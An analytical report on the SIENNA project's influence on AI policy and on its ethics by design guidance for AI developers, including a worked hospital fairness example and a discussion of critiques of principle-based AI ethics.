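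SIENNA's response to UNESCO is the best evidence that its advice changed a text. UNESCO was drafting a recommendation on AI ethics, and Rodrigues and colleagues report that many of SIENNA's suggestions appeared in the next draft. It mentioned human rights more often, put "do no harm" first among its principles, and included redress for people whom AI had harmed. Other respondents could easily have asked for all of these changes. Stronger evidence is that UNESCO stopped treating "trustworthiness" as a separate value, as SIENNA had advised. This was probably a less common request, because "trustworthy AI" was the EU's favoured phrase at the time. However, the account comes from the consortium itself, and Twente did more of the work than Rodrigues did.

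Rodrigues and colleagues found three of their points in UNICEF's summary of the responses, which shows that UNICEF read their submission. They report nothing similar for either of their responses to the Commission, although they last revised the plan in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

The European Parliament's research service cited D4.2, the comparison of national laws, in a September 2020 study on the proposed ethical framework, so the work reached people who advised legislators. Rodrigues and colleagues list two other works that cite D4.2, both SHERPA reports with Rodrigues as first author. They list none that cites D5.6, which was then less than a year old. Her journal articles had more citations, with six for the "toothless" article and four for the one on legal and human rights issues, including one in a paper about detecting pneumonia.

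The consortium emailed its EU policy brief to contacts at the Commission, the Parliament, the EU's fundamental rights agency and its data protection bodies. By 30 March 2021, the brief had been downloaded 200 times from Zenodo, an open research archive. D4.2 had 246 downloads, and D5.6, which covers all three fields, had 186. The consortium sent the national brief to policymakers in 39 countries, but it had only 78 downloads, at most two per country on average. These counts exclude people who read an emailed copy and don't show whether the downloads were by policymakers, students or SIENNA partners.

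The briefs may also have been less useful than the full report, because Trilateral left out the table of priorities, responsible bodies and obstacles. An official who read only the EU brief would have seen the compensation fund among the recommendations but not learned that the team thought it could wait three to five years.

Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledged the consortium's weaknesses. Results came out late, staff changed, and partners sometimes contacted the same outsiders separately because nobody had made clear who was responsible for contacting them. Some studies had problems with method and depth. The grant agreement also put less emphasis on influencing policy, which helps explain why much of the policy work came near the end of the project.

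The shortage of engineers and companies among the partners probably affected the recommendations. The team did consult outsiders, including someone from the security company F-Secure. But they proposed that manufacturers should prevent anyone from installing software that affects a robot's safety at any point in the robot's life, while noting that this would sometimes be infeasible. More engineers in the consortium might have helped them identify those cases.

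## How does the ethics guidance work, and who uses it?

SIENNA's ethics guidance turns general values such as fairness into tasks for the people who build and use AI. Its central method, ethics by design, builds ethical requirements into each stage of a system's design and development. In November 2021 the European Commission's research department issued a version of this method for researchers applying for EU grants, though they don't have to use it.

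Rességuier and colleagues changed their plans for the guidance after outside experts told them that AI didn't need another set of high-level principles. In 2019 the EU's expert group on AI, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the IEEE (an engineers' association) had all published principles, and the team found that these largely agreed. So it wrote operational guidance, meaning instructions for particular groups such as developers or ethics reviewers. D5.4, the resulting report, contains six documents:

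- a strategy for everyone with a part in ethical AI, from developers and regulators to teachers and the media
- ethics by design and ethics of use, a method for building AI systems and for using them
- proposals for winning over industry, mainly through certificates for products, installations and staff
- 27 research ethics guidelines for AI projects
- proposals for teaching AI ethics, with a Harvard University module as the model
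- "Ethics as attention to context", recommendations on what lists of principles leave out

Brey and his Twente colleague Dainow wrote the ethics by design document. A month later, *Methods for translating ethical analysis into instruments for the ethical development* (Brey, Dainow and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other technologies. Rodrigues, who had reviewed D5.4, co-wrote the *Methods* chapter on how research projects can engage policymakers and measure their influence on policy.

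### From values to tasks

Developers have usually discovered ethical problems only after their systems started to cause harm. Brey and Dainow wanted them to plan for ethical requirements from the start, as they would for reliability or security. The Commission's version, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), begins with six values: human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight.

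The method has five layers, each more specific than the one above it. For example, the value of transparency leads to a requirement that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. This requirement leads to the design task of making sure nobody could mistake any part of the system for a human. The developers then fit the task into their usual way of working and choose tools to help them, such as the model card, a standard form for documenting an AI model.

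Under other requirements, a system must not deceive or manipulate people, and its developers must not deliberately encourage addiction to it. Humans must be able to oversee its decisions unless the developers can give compelling reasons why this isn't necessary. Developers must also record how they removed bias from a data set, so that they can answer anyone who later claims that the system is biased.

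Dainow and Brey divide development into six phases, with 63 tasks in all. Developers can repeat or combine the phases and skip tasks that are irrelevant to their project.

| Phase | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Check the system's purpose against the six values |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Write a plan that names who will carry out each ethical task |
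| High-level design | 21 | Include a spoken "emergency stop" if the system obeys voice commands |
| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Use only the personal data that the system needs |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Protect personal data that the system infers as carefully as data people supplied |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Check that users understand they are dealing with a machine |

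Another part of the guidance covers planning, buying, installing and monitoring AI systems. An organisation that buys a system is responsible for whether the system is ethical, even though somebody else built it.

### Fairness in an invented project

Suppose a university team wins an EU grant to predict which patients will miss their hospital appointments. The hospital wants to double-book any slot that will probably go unused. In this hypothetical project, the team follows the tasks that Dainow and Brey set out for fairness.

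While setting the objectives, the team asks whether the system, or the way people use it, could lead to unfair discrimination. It talks to patients and learns that those who miss appointments often have no car or can't get time off work. When these patients do turn up, they may have to wait because someone else is booked into the same slot. The team therefore changes the objective so that the hospital will use the predictions to offer lifts and more convenient times, and won't double-book anyone.

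The team then writes the requirements, including that the system should work equally well for different ethnic groups. It also assesses the ethical risks, including those of unintended uses, and notes that the hospital could later go back to double-booking. A written plan lists who will make each check.

In the high-level design, the team sets up a formal process for choosing fair and accurate data, and a record of those choices for auditors. It gives receptionists and patients a way to report bias. The team also looks for unfairness that doesn't come from the algorithm. For example, offering lifts by text message wouldn't help patients who can't read the messages.

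Dainow and Brey advise developers to assume that data are biased, skewed or incomplete until they can show otherwise. When the team examines the hospital's records, it finds that staff marked patients as absent when the hospital's interpreter had failed to arrive. It also finds that its data-cleaning software deletes everyone without a permanent address, which would remove homeless patients. The team corrects both problems and documents the changes.

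During detailed development, the team checks the algorithm itself. In counterfactual evaluation, for example, the team changes only one fact about a patient, such as ethnicity, and sees whether the prediction changes. This can miss some bias, because a postcode may reveal much the same information, so the team also compares the error rates for each group.

Finally, the team tests the system with hospital staff and a varied group of patients. If it predicts well overall but fails the fairness requirement, it isn't finished, and the team has to treat the failure as seriously as any other bug. Once the system is in use, the hospital should keep monitoring it and give patients a way to complain.

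The team would still have to decide what "equally well" means. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 patients in group A miss their appointments, and 100 out of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the patients who will be absent and wrongly flags 10% of those who will attend. The error rates are equal, but a flag is correct much more often in group A (240 of 310, or 77%) than in group B (80 of 170, or 47%). As long as the groups miss appointments at different rates, no useful system that raises false alarms can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

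In D5.4, Brey and Dainow say they mean fairness in a philosophical rather than a mathematical sense, and the Commission's version doesn't settle which measure of fairness to use either. A sensible choice depends on what happens to the patients the system flags. If they are offered a lift, a false alarm does them no harm, and the worst mistake is to overlook someone. If the hospital double-books them, a false alarm may mean a long wait.

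Dainow and Brey use appointment software as an example of a system that may have only a limited impact on people's lives, unlike software for approving loans, which must be able to explain every decision. That assessment is reasonable for most appointment software, but it would be wrong for the hospital's original plan, and someone has to look at the particular case to notice this.

### The case against relying on principles

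Rességuier and Rodrigues had argued for this kind of attention in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020). They thought AI ethics relied too much on principles, which made it largely ineffective and easy for industry to manipulate, since a company can endorse a broad principle and interpret it as it likes. They warned against using ethics as a substitute for law, partly because of the danger of ethics washing and partly because doing so limits what ethics can achieve.

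Rességuier and Rodrigues proposed an ethics that, in Segerdahl's summary, keeps renewing people's ability to see what is new. AI constantly creates new situations, such as new ways to monitor people or new forms of dependence on technology. Someone who treats ethics as a softer kind of law will check these against existing rules and may miss what is unusual about them. Rességuier and Rodrigues wanted ethicists to work closely with social scientists, who study how technologies affect people in practice.

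In *Ethics as attention to context*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2021) explain that principles have this weakness because a principle written to apply to everyone must leave out the details of any particular situation. The philosopher John Rawls left out such details deliberately with his "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own sex, race or wealth. Rességuier and Rodrigues draw instead on the ethics of care, a feminist approach that began with Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s and gives more weight to actual situations and relationships, including who has power over whom.

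They give several examples of what a general principle can hide. "The cloud" consists of data centres that use huge amounts of energy, though people talk of it as if it had no physical existence. AI systems also depend on very poorly paid workers who label the data. Face recognition trained mainly on white men worked best for them and worst for black women. Developers in the group a system suits best are badly placed to notice such a fault, a problem that the data scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein call the "privilege hazard".

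Many of the article's recommendations are practical. Rességuier and Rodrigues want companies to protect whistleblowers. They want developers to consult the communities that AI affects, and to consider not building a system if its problems are too severe. They want to add to principles, not abolish them. Munn (2022) is harsher in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calling AI principles meaningless, isolated from what the industry does, and toothless.

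One weakness in Rességuier and Rodrigues's case is that a company can claim to pay attention to context as easily as it can claim to follow principles. A false claim about context may even be harder to expose, because there is no list to check the company's conduct against. Rességuier and Rodrigues reasonably answer that ethicists should help people make good decisions in their own situation, and that preventing misuse needs other measures, including law. This fits Rodrigues's legal work, in which she asked for binding rules.

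### Does ethics by design escape the criticism?

Ethics by design looks open to the same objection, since Brey and Dainow chose the six values before anyone had described a project. The Commission's version ends with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a busy team could complete without much thought. The tasks that depend most on circumstances are among the easiest to skip, because developers are asked to consult the people affected only "whenever possible and relevant", and to have an ethicist assess the objectives only if one is available.

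But many ethical problems recur from one project to the next. Data about people are often biased, for example, and a team that had to rediscover this each time would sometimes miss it. A list of tasks makes such checks routine and leaves more time for whatever is unusual about the project. It can also prompt people to look at the context. The hospital team learned about the waiting times because it followed the advice to consult patients. Resseguier and Rodrigues themselves say ethics by design can strengthen developers' ethical judgement, provided that people still use that judgement when applying it.

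The method therefore seems a good answer to the complaint that principles are too abstract, at least for teams that take the optional tasks seriously. It's a much weaker answer to the complaint about industry, because a company could apply it loosely and still cite it as a reason not to regulate. D5.4 may add to this danger, because its proposals for industry include certifying products as ethical. In the strategy at the front of the same report, Brey and Rességuier write that a product can't in itself be called ethical, and that they are offering a method rather than a label.

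D5.6, the legal report, proposed making ethics by design a legal requirement, which would have made the requirement harder to evade. In publicly funded research, the funder can have some of the same effect by refusing to fund a project.

### How the Commission took it up

SIENNA's influence is much easier to show for the ethics guidance than for the legal recommendations. Dainow and Brey wrote both SIENNA's version of the guidance and the Commission's, which they say builds on SIENNA, its sister project SHERPA and the EU's expert group on AI. Albena Kuyumdzhieva, a Commission official who took part in SIENNA's September 2020 workshop on the guidance, coordinated the preparation of the Commission's version. The method began in SHERPA, whose *Ethics by Design* recommends that the Commission provide training and guidelines on it.

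The training came before the written guidance. Rodrigues and colleagues report a session for Commission staff on 4 March 2021 and one the next day for the Commission's outside ethics advisers. SHERPA's training materials, collected by Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), were also piloted with people planning to apply for Horizon Europe grants.

SIENNA also contributed to the ethics self-assessment for AI projects. The first version of the EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* is dated 5 March 2021, the same day as the experts' training. Its section on AI covers projects that only use AI as well as those that develop it, because how people use a system can change its ethical characteristics. AI became a separate topic in the EU's ethics review under Horizon Europe, so applicants had to say whether their project involved it.

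Applicants have to deal with the ethical issues in their project, but they don't have to use Dainow and Brey's method. Dainow and Brey state that it isn't mandatory and that their document isn't official EU guidance, although it contains many requirements with "MUST" in capital letters. Ignoring those requirements could still be risky. If a team believes it can't technically meet a requirement relevant to its project, the importance of that requirement will count in the decision on whether to approve the project.

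The Commission's version is less strict than SIENNA's in places. In D5.4, Brey and Dainow called for a formal ethical risk assessment of every proposed AI system, and for the organisation using it to have procedures for complaints and redress. In the Commission's version, the risk assessment should match the type of research, and applicants should consider "whenever relevant" how people will be able to complain. This makes some sense for basic research, which may be years away from any user, but it also allows applicants to do less. The editing was a little careless. The section on privacy still contains what look like two comments from a reviewer, one of which begins "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts".

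### Use since 2021

The EU's ethics review was still running in 2026. Fernandez-Ranada presented it to applicants in March in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), and the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in HE* (2026) followed in April. But researchers can go through this review without using ethics by design, so the number of projects reviewed would be a poor measure of how many teams use the method.

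Outside Horizon Europe, AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) cites the Commission's version of ethics by design and defines the term in line with it. Other research funders have updated their own ethics forms as the law has changed. *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2025), from Eureka Network, an international network that supports research and development, added a note on the AI Act in 2023 and more on how to implement the Act in June 2025. Applicants may therefore meet ethical and legal questions about AI in the same form.

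Training sessions and citations show that people know about the method, but not that it works. To measure its effect, someone would have to compare similar projects that did and didn't use it, including the finished systems. They could check whether teams that used the method found more bias, found it earlier, or changed a project's objective, as the invented hospital team did. The records that Dainow and Brey ask developers to keep would help, though teams that don't use the method may have no comparable records.
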